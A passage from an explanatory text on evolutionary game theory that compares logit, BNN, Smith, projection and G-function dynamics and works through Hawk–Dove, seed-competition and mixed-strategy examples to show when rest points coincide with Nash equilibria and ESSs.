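where η is a positive number, the noise level. The equation is ẋᵢ = Pᵢ − xᵢ. If η is very large, people choose almost at random. If it is close to zero, they almost always choose the best strategy. At 20 per cent hawks, where hawks earn 0.4 more, a person chooses hawk with probability 0.69 if η = 0.5 and 0.98 if η = 0.1.

Sandholm explains that the same formula arises if people always choose the best option but each payoff includes a random personal component with a particular bell-like distribution, so the noise need not come from mistakes. The rest points are called logit equilibria. Experimental economists fit them to laboratory data under the name "quantal response equilibria".

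#### Why the rest point moves

In the Hawk–Dove game, a person who revises chooses hawk with probability 1/(1 + exp((3x − 1)/η)). At x = 1/3 hawks and doves earn the same, so half of those who revise choose hawk, but only a third of them were hawks before. The share of hawks therefore rises at rate 1/2 − 1/3 = 1/6, whatever the noise level.

The population can rest only where the proportion choosing hawk equals the proportion who are hawks. Fewer than half choose hawk only if doves earn more, so the rest point lies above 1/3. Rearranging the formula shows that doves must earn η ln((1 − x)/x) more than hawks there.

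| Noise level η | Share of hawks at rest | Advantage of doves over hawks | Advantage of doves over the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.401 | 0.202 | 0.081 |
| 0.1 | 0.353 | 0.060 | 0.021 |
| 0.01 | 0.336 | 0.007 | 0.002 |

The rest point approaches 1/3 as the noise vanishes and 1/2 as the noise grows. Positive correlation fails when x lies between the Nash equilibrium and the rest point. For example, with η = 0.5 and x = 0.35, hawks earn 0.05 less than doves, yet their share rises at rate 0.125.

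Osawa also describes the shift using a modified game, in which each strategy i receives a bonus of −η ln xᵢ that is larger for rarer strategies. The Nash equilibria of this game are exactly the logit equilibria of the original. With η = 0.1 and one third hawks, hawks get a bonus of 0.110 and doves 0.041, so an equilibrium of the modified game has more than one third hawks.

*Stabilization Limits of Payoff-Based Higher-Order Replicator Dynamics* (Abdelraouf, Gupta and Shamma, 2026) shows that at a logit equilibrium the best strategy earns at most η ln n more than the average, where n is the number of strategies. In the Hawk–Dove game with η = 0.1, this bound on the error is 0.069, about three times the actual gap.

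A small payoff gap does not guarantee that every Nash equilibrium has a logit equilibrium nearby. Osawa's coordination game with η = 0.1 has rest points very close to 0 and 1 and another at 0.306. The middle one is farther from 1/2 than the corresponding Nash equilibrium because strategy 1 has to earn less than strategy 2, which in this game requires fewer users. With η = 0.5, only one rest point remains, at about 0.98.

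#### Why symmetric games hide the shift

Sandholm illustrates the dynamics with Rock–Paper–Scissors, where the logit rest point is exactly the Nash equilibrium because of the game's symmetry. The equilibrium has equal shares of rock, paper and scissors, and people who face equal payoffs choose each with equal probability. The shift would also be absent in Sandholm's version of the Hawk–Dove game, where the equilibrium is at one half.

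If all strategies are in use at a Nash equilibrium, they earn the same, so people choose each with probability 1/n, and the state is at rest only if every share is 1/n. An equilibrium with an unused strategy is never at rest, because people choose every strategy with positive probability. Abdelraouf and colleagues prove the corresponding result for a related learning rule whose rest points are also logit equilibria.

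Logit choice with little noise is much closer to perfect optimisation than BNN choice, in which people sometimes give up the best strategy for a mediocre one. Yet of the two, only the BNN dynamic has rest points that are exactly the Nash equilibria. Sandholm concludes that near-optimal choice is not what makes rest points coincide with equilibria. People following the BNN protocol stop switching when nobody can gain, but under logit choice they continue, and the flows between strategies generally do not balance at a Nash equilibrium.

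### The five dynamics compared

The table separates the two halves of Nash stationarity.

| Dynamic | Payoffs a person must know | Are the switch rates continuous? | Is every Nash equilibrium a rest point? | Is every rest point a Nash equilibrium? | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replicator | Their own, another person's, or both | Yes | Yes | No | People cannot copy a strategy that nobody uses |
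| Smith | Their own and one alternative's | Yes | Yes | Yes | People switch to any better strategy, used or unused, and never to a worse one |
| BNN | One strategy's and the population average | Yes | Yes | Yes | If any strategy beats the average, some strategy in use loses users and gains none |
| Best response | Those of all strategies | No | Yes, but the population may also be able to leave | Yes | A population can stay put only if every strategy in use is a best one |
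| Logit | Those of all strategies | Yes | Only if all shares are equal | Only if all shares are equal | People who face equal payoffs choose all strategies equally often |

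## G-function dynamics: fitness as a function of an individual's trait

The dynamics so far describe how the shares of a population using each strategy on a fixed list change over time. Many biological traits vary continuously instead. A finch's beak, for example, can have any depth within a range, and natural selection shifts the average depth gradually. Beak depth may also affect the number of finches, which population shares leave out. G-function dynamics track both numbers and traits, with one equation for the number of individuals of each type and another for that type's average trait.

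### One formula for every trait

"G-function" is short for fitness-generating function. G(v, u, x) is the growth rate of an individual with trait v in a community whose types have traits u = (u₁, …, uₙ) and numbers x = (x₁, …, xₙ). Each xᵢ is the number of individuals of type i, not their share of the community. In ecology the types are usually species.

Setting v equal to uᵢ gives the growth rate of type i. Kronik and Cohen (2009) call v a "virtual strategy" in *Evolutionary Games in Space* because it can take any value, including one that no individual has. This makes G convenient for checking the Nash condition, which concerns unused strategies as well as used ones.

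One G-function covers all individuals for whom the same trait has the same consequences. Thomas Vincent and Joel Brown, who developed the method, build the function from a group's feasible traits, its trade-offs and limitations, and its environment in *G-functions for the Darwinian game*, a chapter of their 2005 textbook. *Evolutionary Game Theory: Darwinian Dynamics and the G Function Approach* (Bukkuri and Brown, 2021) gives the example that wolves and moose on an island need two G-functions.

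Suppose that animals feed in pairs. An animal that puts in effort v while its partner puts in u obtains v(1 − v − u), because each unit of effort brings in less as the total effort rises. Crowding lowers everyone's growth rate by x/900, where x is the size of the population. Then

G(v, u, x) = v(1 − v − u) − x/900.

If 100 animals all put in effort 0.2, they grow at rate 0.009. A single animal among them with effort 0.3 would grow at rate 0.039.

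### The two equations

The numbers and the trait of each type change according to

- ẋᵢ = xᵢ G(v, u, x) at v = uᵢ (population dynamics);
- u̇ᵢ = kᵢ ∂G/∂v at v = uᵢ (strategy dynamics).

The slope ∂G/∂v is the change in an individual's growth rate per unit change in its own trait, with everyone else's trait held fixed. The trait moves up this slope at a speed set by the positive number kᵢ. In the feeding example the slope is 1 − 2v − u. Setting v = u gives u̇ = k(1 − 3u), so effort rises when it is below 1/3 and falls when it is above.

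Vincent, Cohen and Brown (1993), in *Evolution via strategy dynamics*, added the trait equation to an earlier theory that could only predict end states. It follows from the replicator dynamic if the individuals of a type differ slightly and their offspring inherit the differences:

1. Let a share qⱼ of the type have trait vⱼ, and let u be the average trait.
2. By the replicator dynamic, the share of variant j changes at rate qⱼ(G(vⱼ) − Ḡ), where Ḡ is the type's average growth rate.
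3. The average trait therefore changes at a rate equal to the covariance between trait and growth rate.
4. If the variants are close together, G is almost a straight line across them. The covariance is then the slope of that line times the variance of the trait.

So kᵢ is the variance of the trait within type i. Suppose half of the feeding animals put in effort 0.19 and half 0.21. Against a partner with the average effort of 0.2, the harder workers get 0.1239 and the others 0.1159. The share of harder workers rises at rate 1/4 × 0.008 = 0.002, which raises the average effort at rate 0.002 × 0.02 = 0.00004. The formula gives the same rate, since the variance times the slope is 0.0001 × 0.4.

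Adaptive dynamics, a closely related theory, predicts the same direction of change from different assumptions. *An adaptive dynamics framework for microbial ecology and evolution* explains that the theory assumes mutations are so rare that each mutant either takes over the population or dies out before the next one appears. The speed of evolution then depends on how often mutations occur and how large they are, whereas in the G-function derivation it depends on variation already present. Adaptive dynamics also assumes that population sizes settle before the trait changes noticeably. Vincent and Brown say in *Darwinian dynamics*, another chapter of their textbook, that this is generally but not always true.

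### The ESS maximum principle and Nash equilibrium

At a rest point, each type is either extinct or has a growth rate of zero, and the slope ∂G/∂v is zero at each type's trait. In the feeding example, a surviving population rests at u = 1/3 and x = 100.

An ESS must satisfy a stronger condition, the ESS maximum principle. When the types in a community have settled at constant numbers, a rare newcomer with trait v hardly affects the others, so it initially grows at rate G(v, u, x). If this rate is positive, the newcomer can invade. So at an ESS, G as a function of v must reach its maximum value, zero, at the traits of the surviving types.

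This is the Nash condition, with growth rates as payoffs and a continuous range of traits in place of a list of strategies. A Nash equilibrium among surviving types is also a rest point, provided that their traits lie inside the feasible range, because the slope at the top of a smooth hill is zero. (At the edge of the range the slope can point outwards. Bukkuri and Brown mention cancer cells that would benefit from more drug resistance but cannot produce any more of the proteins that pump the drug out.)

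The converse fails because the slope depends only on traits very close to those in use. A population can rest where a small change in an individual's trait would barely affect its fitness, even though a larger change would make it much higher.

#### An example where the two agree

In the feeding example, when u = 1/3 and x = 100, the growth rate of an individual with effort v is

v(2/3 − v) − 1/9 = −(v − 1/3)².

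This is zero at v = 1/3 and negative everywhere else. No effort does better, so the rest point is a Nash equilibrium. (It is only a coincidence that the Nash share of hawks is also 1/3.)

A common mistake is to set v = u before taking the slope. When every animal puts in the same effort, each gets u(1 − 2u), which is highest at u = 1/4. But if everyone puts in 1/4, each gets 1/8, and an animal that puts in 3/8 instead gets 9/64, which is more. The population would be 112.5 animals at u = 1/4 instead of 100, but selection moves effort away from that level. Bukkuri and Brown explain that leaving v out of G turns a model of individual selection into one of group selection, in which individuals act to maximise the growth of the whole group.

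### A rest point where every other trait does better

Ecologists picture G as an adaptive landscape, a graph of G against v for fixed u and x. Strategy dynamics move each type uphill. But the landscape changes as u and x change, so a type moving uphill can end at a local minimum of G.

The standard example uses Lotka–Volterra competition. Let v be the size of seed that a bird prefers. Medium-sized seeds, at v = 0, are the most plentiful, and the number of birds that the habitat can support, its carrying capacity, is K(v) = 100 exp(−v²/8). This is a bell curve of width (standard deviation) 2. Birds compete less when they prefer different sizes. A bird with preference u has exp(−(v − u)²/2) times the effect on a bird with preference v that another v-bird would have, which is a bell curve of width 1. With one type present,

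G(v, u, x) = r[1 − x exp(−(v − u)²/2)/K(v)],

where r is the growth rate of a bird without competitors.

A single type with trait u settles at x = K(u), where the slope is −ru/4. The trait therefore moves towards 0 from either side and comes to rest there, with 100 birds. A mutant with v = 1 can invade this population. The habitat could support 88.2 birds of its kind, and the 100 residents affect it as much as 60.7 of its own kind would, so it grows at rate r(1 − 60.7/88.2), or about 0.31r. At this rest point, a mutant with trait v grows at rate r[1 − exp(−3v²/8)]. This rate is positive for every v except 0, so the population has evolved to the trait with the lowest growth rate.

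It moves uphill all the way there. When the residents are at u = 0.5, the bottom of the valley is at v = 0.667, so fitness at 0.5 increases towards 0. In general the bottom is at 4u/3, a third farther from 0 than the residents. As the residents approach 0, so does the bottom of the valley, and the two meet at 0.

#### The condition on the two widths

Let σ_K be the width of the carrying-capacity curve and σ_a the width of the competition curve. The population still evolves to u = 0, where the growth rate of a mutant is

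G(v) = r[1 − exp(−(v²/2)(1/σ_a² − 1/σ_K²))].

If σ_a is smaller than σ_K, the exponent is negative and every mutant grows. If σ_a is larger, every mutant declines. If the widths are equal, every mutant has the same fitness as the residents. So u = 0 is a Nash equilibrium exactly when σ_a ≥ σ_K, meaning that competition extends at least as far along the range of traits as the resources do.

| Mutant's trait v | Growth rate with σ_K = 2, σ_a = 1 | Growth rate with σ_K = 1, σ_a = 2 |
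|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.09r | −0.10r |
| 1 | 0.31r | −0.45r |
| 2 | 0.78r | −3.48r |

A mutant with a different trait from the residents faces less competition but has fewer resources. If competition falls off faster than resources as the trait difference grows, the mutant gains more fitness from reduced competition than it loses from having fewer resources.

### Convergence stability

Convergence to a trait and resistance to invasion are separate properties, and *Evolution of noisy learning in games* (2025) gives the standard test for each. Let D(u) be the slope ∂G/∂v at v = u when everyone has trait u. A rest point is convergence stable if D changes from positive to negative there as u increases, so that nearby populations evolve towards it. It resists invasion by similar mutants if the fitness landscape curves downwards there (∂²G/∂v² < 0).

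A Nash equilibrium can fail the first test. In one of Kronik and Cohen's examples, a competition model with a single type,

G(v, u, x) = K − v² + 10vu − x,

where K is a constant. If everyone has trait 0, the numbers settle at K and a mutant grows at rate −v², so no trait does better. But the slope at v = u is 8u, so a population that starts slightly above 0 evolves upwards and one that starts slightly below evolves downwards. If the residents are at 0.1, for example, any mutant between 0.1 and 0.9 grows faster than they do.

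| Example | Rest point | Change in D per unit of u | Curvature ∂²G/∂v² | Nash equilibrium? | Do nearby populations evolve to it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feeding in pairs | 1/3 | −3 | −2 | Yes | Yes |
| Seed sizes, widths 2 and 1 | 0 | −r/4 | +3r/4 | No | Yes |
| Kronik and Cohen's model | 0 | +8 | −2 | Yes | No |

For this reason, Kronik and Cohen treat a trait that satisfies the maximum principle only as a candidate ESS. Like Bukkuri and Brown, they call a candidate an ESS only if it is also convergence stable, whereas Maynard Smith's definition requires only that it resist invasion. A Nash equilibrium can have a flat fitness landscape, as in the Hawk–Dove game, where every probability of escalating gives the same payoff at the equilibrium.

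### Branching

At a convergence-stable fitness minimum, mutants with slightly higher or lower trait values do better than the residents, and the population may split into two types that evolve apart. Biologists call this an evolutionary branching point. *Evolutionary dynamics of continuous public goods games in structured populations* (2025) describes branching in a model of cooperation, where it can produce coexisting high and low investors.

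Suppose the seed example has two bird types, with traits w and −w. Each type settles at K(w)/(1 + exp(−2w²)) birds. The traits stop changing when the slope of fitness at w is zero, which happens when exp(2w²) = 7, or w ≈ 0.986, with about 77 birds of each type. This is still not a Nash equilibrium, because both types are again at fitness minima and a newcomer with trait 0 would grow at rate 0.047r.

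This model has a Nash equilibrium with infinitely many types. If birds' traits follow a bell curve with variance 4 − 1 = 3 and there are 200 birds, competition is proportional to carrying capacity, so every trait has a growth rate of zero and the landscape is flat. Honasoge, Vincent and colleagues (2025), in *Hyper Diversity, Species Richness, and Community Structure in ESS and Non-ESS Communities*, report that the model's ESS generally jumps from one species to infinitely many as the range of resources widens.

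Predators can also cause branching. In Bukkuri and Brown's simulations, a prey species evolves to the trait that maximises its carrying capacity, and its predator's trait follows. When Bukkuri and Brown triple the predator's maximum chance of catching prey, the same trait becomes a fitness minimum for the prey. They then add a second prey species with a slightly different starting trait, and the two prey species move to opposite sides of the predator's trait. They compare this to land snails in the Sierra Elvira in Spain, which have evolved two defences against rats. Narrow shells let the snails hide where rats cannot follow, and high shells make them hard for rats to handle.

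### Local peaks and extinct types

Any small mutation away from a fitness minimum raises fitness, so a minimum is easy to detect. It is harder to recognise that a peak is only local, because every small mutation lowers fitness even though some distant trait does better.

Honasoge and colleagues found such a case in a version of the seed model with unequal competition, in which individuals with larger traits suppress those with smaller traits more than the reverse. The variance of their competition curve is 4, and they vary the variance of the carrying-capacity curve. When it is 4, the ESS is a single species with trait 1.21. When it is 96, the ESS has five species, but a community that starts with fewer has trouble getting there:

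| Number of species | Where evolution takes their traits | Position in the landscape |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29.11 | At a minimum |
| 2 | 13.05 and 16.79 | The lower one is at a minimum |
| 3 | 4.81, 8.42 and 11.92 | The lowest one is at a minimum |
| 4 | −0.73, 2.92, 6.41 and 9.94 | All at local peaks |
| 5 | −5.33, −1.43, 2.19, 5.70 and 9.25 | All at global peaks |

The single species evolves to a trait at which the habitat supports 1.2 individuals, compared with 100 at trait 0. Each increase in the trait gives an individual an advantage over its neighbours, and the population shrinks as a result.

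With four species, evolution stops at a rest point that is not a Nash equilibrium, because some much lower traits would have positive growth rates. A fitness valley separates these traits from the lowest trait among the four species, so neither gradual change nor small mutations can reach them. When a fifth or sixth species was added, the community often returned to the same four. The five-species ESS appeared only when the new species had a trait far below the others. Honasoge and colleagues note that an ESS is easier to find by solving the conditions of the maximum principle directly than by simulating evolution.

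A rest point can also fail to be a Nash equilibrium because a type is extinct. If xᵢ is zero, the population equation keeps it at zero, however fast the type would grow if it were present. Suppose we add a third type, with trait 0 and no members, to the two types of birds at 0.986 and −0.986. The slope at 0 is zero by symmetry, so nothing changes, although a single bird of the third type would multiply. The replicator dynamic has the same weakness when nobody uses the best strategy. In G-function dynamics, though, adding a few birds with the missing trait may not lead to a Nash equilibrium, because the community can come to rest at another minimum or local peak.

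### Communities with too many species

A community can also have more species than its ESS. Honasoge and colleagues studied this by switching off the trait equation, so that population sizes settle while traits stay fixed. This approximates nature if traits change much more slowly than population sizes. Each surviving species then has a growth rate of zero, but its trait need not be at a fitness peak.

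In one example with a one-species ESS at 1.21, species with traits −0.50 and 1.90 can coexist indefinitely, at about 28 and 50 individuals. Each can invade a population of the other. A species with an intermediate trait could invade the pair, so the community is not at a Nash equilibrium. If the traits can evolve, both move to 1.21.

Honasoge and colleagues conjecture that a community can have up to n(s + 1) species, where n is the number of species at the ESS and s is the number of traits each species has. For a five-species ESS with one trait, the limit would be ten. In 150 attempts they often found seven species and once found eight, but never nine or ten. They suspect that larger communities are harder to find because each species competes with more of the others.

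Many species can therefore live together at steady numbers even if some lack the best available trait. Honasoge and colleagues think that invasions, climate change and changes in land use have probably moved most natural communities away from their ESS.

In one study, when each species had two traits instead of one, a single species always came to rest at a saddle point, which is a peak in some directions and a valley in others. This was unexpected, because a wider range of resources had produced more species in the one-trait case. Other species could invade, but the invader drove out the resident and then evolved to the same saddle point, even when up to eleven species were introduced. The study does not explain this result.

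### Karev's objection

Karev (2023) argues in *On the scope of applicability of the models of Darwinian dynamics* that Vincent and Brown's equations do not follow from the growth of the individual variants unless G is a straight line in v. The paper makes three criticisms of differing strength.

A type's growth rate is the average of its variants' growth rates, but Vincent and Brown calculate it from the type's average trait. In Karev's example, G = v² and half the population has trait 1 and half trait 2. The average growth rate is 2.5, whereas the growth rate at the average trait is 2.25. The error is approximately half the trait variance times the curvature of G, so it is small when the variance is small. In the seed example, with a trait variance of 0.01, the bird population would settle about 0.9 per cent above the predicted 100, partly because birds that differ slightly compete a little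 less.

Karev also wrongly concludes that the strategy equation needs an extra term, minus half the variance times the curvature. The derivation includes the curvature of G in the average growth rate but leaves it out of the variants' own growth rates. When both include it, the effects cancel if the variation is symmetric about the average. In Karev's own example, the share with trait 2 rises at rate 1/4 × (4 − 1) = 0.75, so the average trait also rises at 0.75. The strategy equation gives the same rate, variance times slope = 0.25 × 3 = 0.75, while Karev's corrected version gives 0.5. Asymmetric variation does add a term, but not the one Karev proposes.

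Vincent and Brown treat the variance as constant, but Karev shows that their argument for this contains a calculus error. Even when G = v, only a normal distribution keeps a constant variance. Some symmetric distributions start with an arbitrarily small variance that then grows without limit. If the trait has an upper bound, the variance eventually shrinks to zero as the whole population approaches that bound. Some of Karev's most striking simulations start with traits spread evenly from 0 to 10, whereas the equations assume narrow variation. But the symmetric distributions show that a small initial variance doesn't guarantee that the variance will stay small.

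Karev's paper seems to have received no published reply. Honasoge and colleagues use both equations in 2025 without citing it.

A changing variance affects the speed of the strategy dynamics but not where the slope is zero. At a fitness peak, variants near the average grow fastest, so the variance shrinks, which makes little difference to the rest point. At a fitness minimum, variants far from the average grow fastest, so the variance increases. In the seed example with r = 1, a normal distribution with variance 0.01 centred on 0 takes about 67 time units to double its variance, and about 33 more to double it again. Under the two G-function equations for a single type, the population stays at trait value 0 for ever, whereas under the replicator dynamic for its variants it spreads out.

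## When individuals themselves use mixed strategies

G-functions can also describe a trait that is itself a mixed strategy. Let v be the probability that an animal escalates in a Hawk–Dove contest, and suppose that everyone else escalates with probability u. The animal earns v(2 − 4u) + (1 − v)(1 − u). Subtracting what the residents earn gives its advantage over them:

G(v, u) = (v − u)(1 − 3u).

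This G-function leaves out population size, so a value of zero means that an individual does as well as the residents. Its slope in v is 1 − 3u, so the strategy dynamics are u̇ = k(1 − 3u), with a rest point at u = 1/3.

At u = 0.2, G is a straight line in v with slope 0.4. Every mutant that escalates more often than the residents does better than they do, and a pure hawk does best, with an advantage of 0.32. At u = 1/3 the line is horizontal and G is zero for every v, so the residents' trait is a maximum, but so is every other trait. Requiring a strict peak, like the one at effort 1/3 in the feeding example, would therefore rule out a state that is both a Nash equilibrium and an ESS.

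### Why the landscape is flat

An animal's expected payoff is the average of the payoffs to hawk and dove, weighted by its own probabilities of playing each, so it is linear in v. If the line sloped up or down, the animal could do better with a different probability, so at a mixed equilibrium the line must be flat.

Bishop, Broom and Southwell (2019) recount in *Chris Cannings* how Cannings and his student Tim Bishop came to prove this for games in general in the 1970s. They were studying the war of attrition, a contest where whoever waits longer wins a prize and both sides' payoffs fall the longer the loser stays. They proved two results that also hold for matrix games, and authors differ on which one they call the "Bishop–Cannings theorem".

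All pure strategies used in an ESS earn the same payoff against it. If one earned more than the ESS, it could invade, and if one earned less, a mixture without it could invade.

The other result limits which ESSs can exist in the same game. Let p be an ESS, and let q be a different mixed strategy that uses only pure strategies that tie with p against p. Then q is not an ESS. The proof takes two steps:

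1. Since q is a mixture of strategies that tie with p, it ties with p too. The second ESS condition therefore applies, and p earns more against q than q earns against itself.
2. So q is not a best reply to itself, which means that it is not even a Nash equilibrium.

It follows that an ESS using every pure strategy is the only ESS of its game. Once we know that escalating with probability 1/3 is an ESS of the Hawk–Dove game, we need not check pure hawk or pure dove.

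The population still resists invasion on this flat landscape because the landscape tilts against mutants when they become common. If 10 per cent of a population that escalates with probability 1/3 become pure hawks, the average probability of escalating rises to 0.4 and the landscape's slope falls from 0 to −0.2. The hawks then earn about 0.133 less than the residents.

In two-strategy matrix games this resistance goes together with convergence. If D(u) is the slope, then G(v, u) = (v − u)D(u). A rare mutant with trait u* can invade residents with trait u if (u* − u)D(u) is positive, which is also the condition for the residents to evolve towards u*. Meszéna, Kisdi and colleagues (2001), in *Evolutionary Optimisation Models and Matrix Games*, prove a version of this for any number of strategies and contrast it with curved landscapes, where resistance and convergence are independent. The bird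 population that evolved to a fitness minimum and Kronik and Cohen's equilibrium that repels its neighbours are possible only because G curves in those models.

Meszéna and colleagues also point out that the two kinds of model make different predictions in the field. If a population is at a fitness peak, unusual individuals should do worse than typical ones, whereas at a mixed ESS all the behaviours in use should do equally well. They cite field studies that found each pattern.

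### A maximum principle for matrix games

Vincent and Cressman (2000), in *An ESS maximum principle for matrix games*, adapted the G-function method to this setting. They express fitness in terms of strategy frequencies and show that G must still reach its maximum, though not necessarily a strict one, at every strategy in the ESS. In the Hawk–Dove game, 1/3 is the only candidate that satisfies this principle, because at any other u, G is a sloping line with its maximum at an end of the range, away from the residents' strategy. The second ESS condition is then needed to confirm that 1/3 is an ESS.

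According to Vincent and Cressman, one advantage is that a single G-function gives both pure and mixed solutions, depending on which traits are allowed. If the only traits are v = 0 and v = 1, both types can maximize G only if u, now the population's average, is 1/3, so the solution is a community of one third hawks and two thirds doves. If v can be any probability, a single type with trait 1/3 is also a solution.

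Vincent and Brown (2005), in *Matrix games*, also apply the principle to games whose payoffs are not linear in the population's frequencies. One of Vincent and Cressman's examples is the sex ratio game. In its usual form, a mother with a share v of sons, in a population where the share is u, has fitness proportional to v/u + (1 − v)/(1 − u). This expression is strongly nonlinear in u but linear in v, and at u = 1/2 it equals 2 for every v. The landscape is flat again because the Bishop–Cannings argument requires linearity only in the individual's own strategy.

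### What happens at the edge of the range

In the Hawk–Dove game, the slope is zero only at the Nash equilibrium, but some matrix games have a Nash equilibrium where the slope is not zero. One example is a Prisoner's Dilemma in which cooperating costs a player 1 and gives the opponent 3. If residents defect with probability u, a mutant that defects with probability v saves v − u in expected costs compared with them and receives the same benefits from others, so G(v, u) = v − u and the slope is 1 everywhere. The only Nash equilibrium is u = 1, where everyone defects, but the equation u̇ = k has no rest point and would carry the probability past 1.

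A modeller therefore has to decide what happens at the edge. One option is to stop the trait there when the slope points outwards. Another is to multiply the slope by u(1 − u), which is zero at u = 0 and u = 1.

| | Rest points, Hawk–Dove | Rest points, Prisoner's Dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| Slope = 0 | 1/3 | None |
| Slope, stopped at the edge | 1/3 | 1 |
| Slope × u(1 − u) | 0, 1/3 and 1 | 0 and 1 |
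| *Nash equilibria* | *1/3* | *1* |

The weighting u(1 − u) gives the replicator dynamic. This weighting has a biological meaning because the speed k in the strategy dynamics is the variance of the trait. If every individual is a pure hawk or a pure dove, the trait is 1 for a share u of the population and 0 for the rest, so its variance is u(1 − u). The G-function equations are exact in this case because Karev's objection does not apply when G is linear.

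#### The same three rules for n strategies

Suppose everyone plays the mixed strategy u = (u₁, …, uₙ), and let F(u) list the payoffs to the pure strategies. A mutant playing v has the advantage G(v, u) = (v − u)·F(u). If the mutant changes its strategy by a small amount in direction z, its payoff changes in proportion to z·F(u). The direction z is feasible if its entries add up to zero and it does not lower a probability that is already zero.

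Moving probability from strategy j to strategy i changes the payoff in proportion to Fᵢ − Fⱼ, so the *slope = 0* rule holds for every pair of strategies exactly when all n payoffs are equal. Every such state is a Nash equilibrium, but the rule excludes any equilibrium where an unused strategy earns less than those in use.

*Slope projected onto the feasible directions.* Here the population moves in the feasible direction z that is closest to F, meaning the one that minimises the squared distance

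|F − z|² = |F|² − 2 z·F + |z|².

If u is a Nash equilibrium, every feasible direction z is a positive multiple of y − u for some state y, so the Nash inequality gives z·F ≤ 0. Every nonzero z is then farther from F than zero is, and the population does not move. If u is not a Nash equilibrium, some feasible z has z·F > 0. For small positive h, moving from zero to hz changes the squared distance to F by −2h z·F + h²|z|², which is negative. Zero is therefore not the closest feasible direction to F, and the population moves. So the rest points are exactly the Nash equilibria.

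*Slope weighted by the variation among pure types.* With n types, the variance becomes a table of variances uᵢ(1 − uᵢ) and covariances −uᵢuⱼ. Multiplying it by the payoffs gives, for strategy i,

uᵢ(1 − uᵢ)Fᵢ − (the sum of uᵢuⱼFⱼ over all other j) = uᵢ(Fᵢ − F̄).

This is the replicator dynamic again, with its false rest points at states where an unused strategy would earn more.

### The projection dynamic

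Anna Nagurney and Ding Zhang introduced the projected rule in transport research in the 1990s, and economists know it as the projection dynamic. Lahkar and Sandholm (2008), in *The Projection Dynamic and the Geometry of Population Games*, treat u as the shares of a population using each pure strategy, and prove the match with Nash equilibrium geometrically, as above. While all strategies are in use, the equation is

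ẋᵢ = Fᵢ − (F₁ + … + Fₙ)/n.

The average here is unweighted, so every strategy in it counts equally, however many people use it. With payoffs 1, 0 and 2 and shares 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the rates of change are 0, −1 and +1. If nobody uses strategy 2, its share cannot fall, so the formula leaves it out of the average and the rates become −0.5, 0 and +0.5. An unused strategy with a high enough payoff is included in the average and gains users at once. In the Hawk–Dove game the equation is ẋ = (1 − 3x)/2, even at x = 0, so the share of hawks in an all-dove population starts growing at rate 1/2.

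Daniel Friedman's linear dynamic, which is older than the projection dynamic, uses the same formula when all strategies are in use but keeps the share of every unused strategy at zero. In the Hawk–Dove game the two rules agree at every state except all-dove and all-hawk, which are rest points only under Friedman's rule.

The projection dynamic comes from an unusual protocol in which people leave a strategy at a rate inversely proportional to the share of people using it. Lahkar and Sandholm call this "revision driven by insecurity". They suggest a story in which each person keeps meeting random others until one of them uses the same strategy, and becomes more inclined to switch the longer this takes. Sandholm, Dokumacı and Lahkar (2008) show in *The Projection Dynamic and the Replicator Dynamic* that replacing just the factor xⱼ with 1/(nxᵢ) in any of the three standard copying protocols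 turns the replicator dynamic into the projection dynamic, as long as all strategies are in use.

Rare strategies can therefore vanish quickly. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, if 1 per cent of people cooperate, each of them switches at rate 1/(2 × 0.01) = 50. The share of cooperators falls at the constant rate 1/2 and reaches zero after 0.02 time units, whereas under the Smith dynamic it would keep shrinking without ever reaching zero. The share's rate of change then jumps from −1/2 to 0. Lahkar and Sandholm show that there is still exactly one path forward from each state. The path backward is not always unique, since an all-defecting population could have come from many starting points.

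Because of this jumpiness, a dominated strategy can survive under the projection dynamic. Sandholm and colleagues study a Rock–Paper–Scissors game with a fourth strategy, Twin, that always earns 0.1 less than Scissors. Twin dies out under the replicator dynamic. Under the projection dynamic, Twin loses ground to Scissors while all strategies are in use, but once its share is zero it cannot fall further. Scissors then loses users while Twin does not, so the gap between their shares closes and Twin comes back. Although the rest points of the projection dynamic are the Nash equilibria, the population does not settle at one. It settles into a cycle in which Twin's share swings between zero and about 36 per cent.

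### Populations with many mixed strategies

So far everyone has shared one probability of escalating, or has been a pure hawk or dove. Boccabella, Natalini and Pareschi (2010), in *On a continuous mixed strategies model for evolutionary game theory*, allow any mixture of types. Each individual has a fixed probability p, which its offspring inherit, and the number of individuals with each p grows according to their payoff. In the Hawk–Dove game, if M is the population's mean probability, the share of type p has the growth rate

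(p − M)(1 − 3M).

The mean follows the strategy dynamics, with the variance of p as the speed:

Ṁ = (variance of p) × (1 − 3M).

These equations have two kinds of rest point. In the first, M = 1/3 and every growth rate is zero, whatever the distribution of p. For example, one third of the population may be pure hawks and the rest pure doves, everyone may escalate with probability 1/3, or half may never escalate while the other half escalate with probability 2/3. All of these distributions are Nash equilibria, since hawk and dove earn the same when M = 1/3, and the game does not favour any of them over the others.

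Which rest point the population reaches depends on its starting mix of types. The ratio between the shares of two types changes at a relative rate proportional to the difference between their probabilities. At any later time, the share of type p is therefore its starting share multiplied by exp(cp), where c is the same for all types, and rescaled so that the shares add up to 1. Suppose the probabilities are initially spread evenly from 0 to 1, with a mean of 1/2. For the mean to fall to 1/3, c must reach about −2.15. Individuals who never escalate are then about 8.6 times as common as those who always do.

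The other kind of rest point is a population in which everyone has the same p, whatever its value. The variance of p is then zero, so selection cannot change the population. If only the types 0 and 0.2 exist, the 0.2 type always does better, and the population approaches a state where everyone escalates with probability 0.2. In that state, playing hawk would earn 1.2 and playing dove 0.8, so it is not a Nash equilibrium of the Hawk–Dove game. If the types are 0.2 and 0.5 instead, their range includes the equilibrium value 1/3, and the population settles at that mean, with four ninths of its members on 0.5.

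This false rest point would be hard to spot. An observer of the all-dove population might wonder what would happen if somebody played hawk, but here a fifth of all moves are already hawk moves. No individual, however, escalates more than a fifth of the time. The result that a rest point with all strategies present is a Nash equilibrium does not apply, because this model counts each mixed strategy as a separate strategy, and most of them are absent. The rest point is even stable against small changes in the shares of the two existing types. A single newcomer that played hawk more than a fifth of the time would upset it, although one that did so with probability 0.21 would multiply at a rate of only 0.004.

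### Individuals who adjust their own probabilities

Pinasco, Rodriguez-Cartabia and Saintier (2020), in *Evolutionary Game Theory in Mixed Strategies*, object that individuals in this model cannot learn. In their model, players change their mixed strategies after each encounter. Its mathematics comes from the kinetic theory of gases, which derives the behaviour of a gas from collisions between pairs of particles.

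1. Two players meet at random, and each draws a pure strategy from their own mixed strategy.
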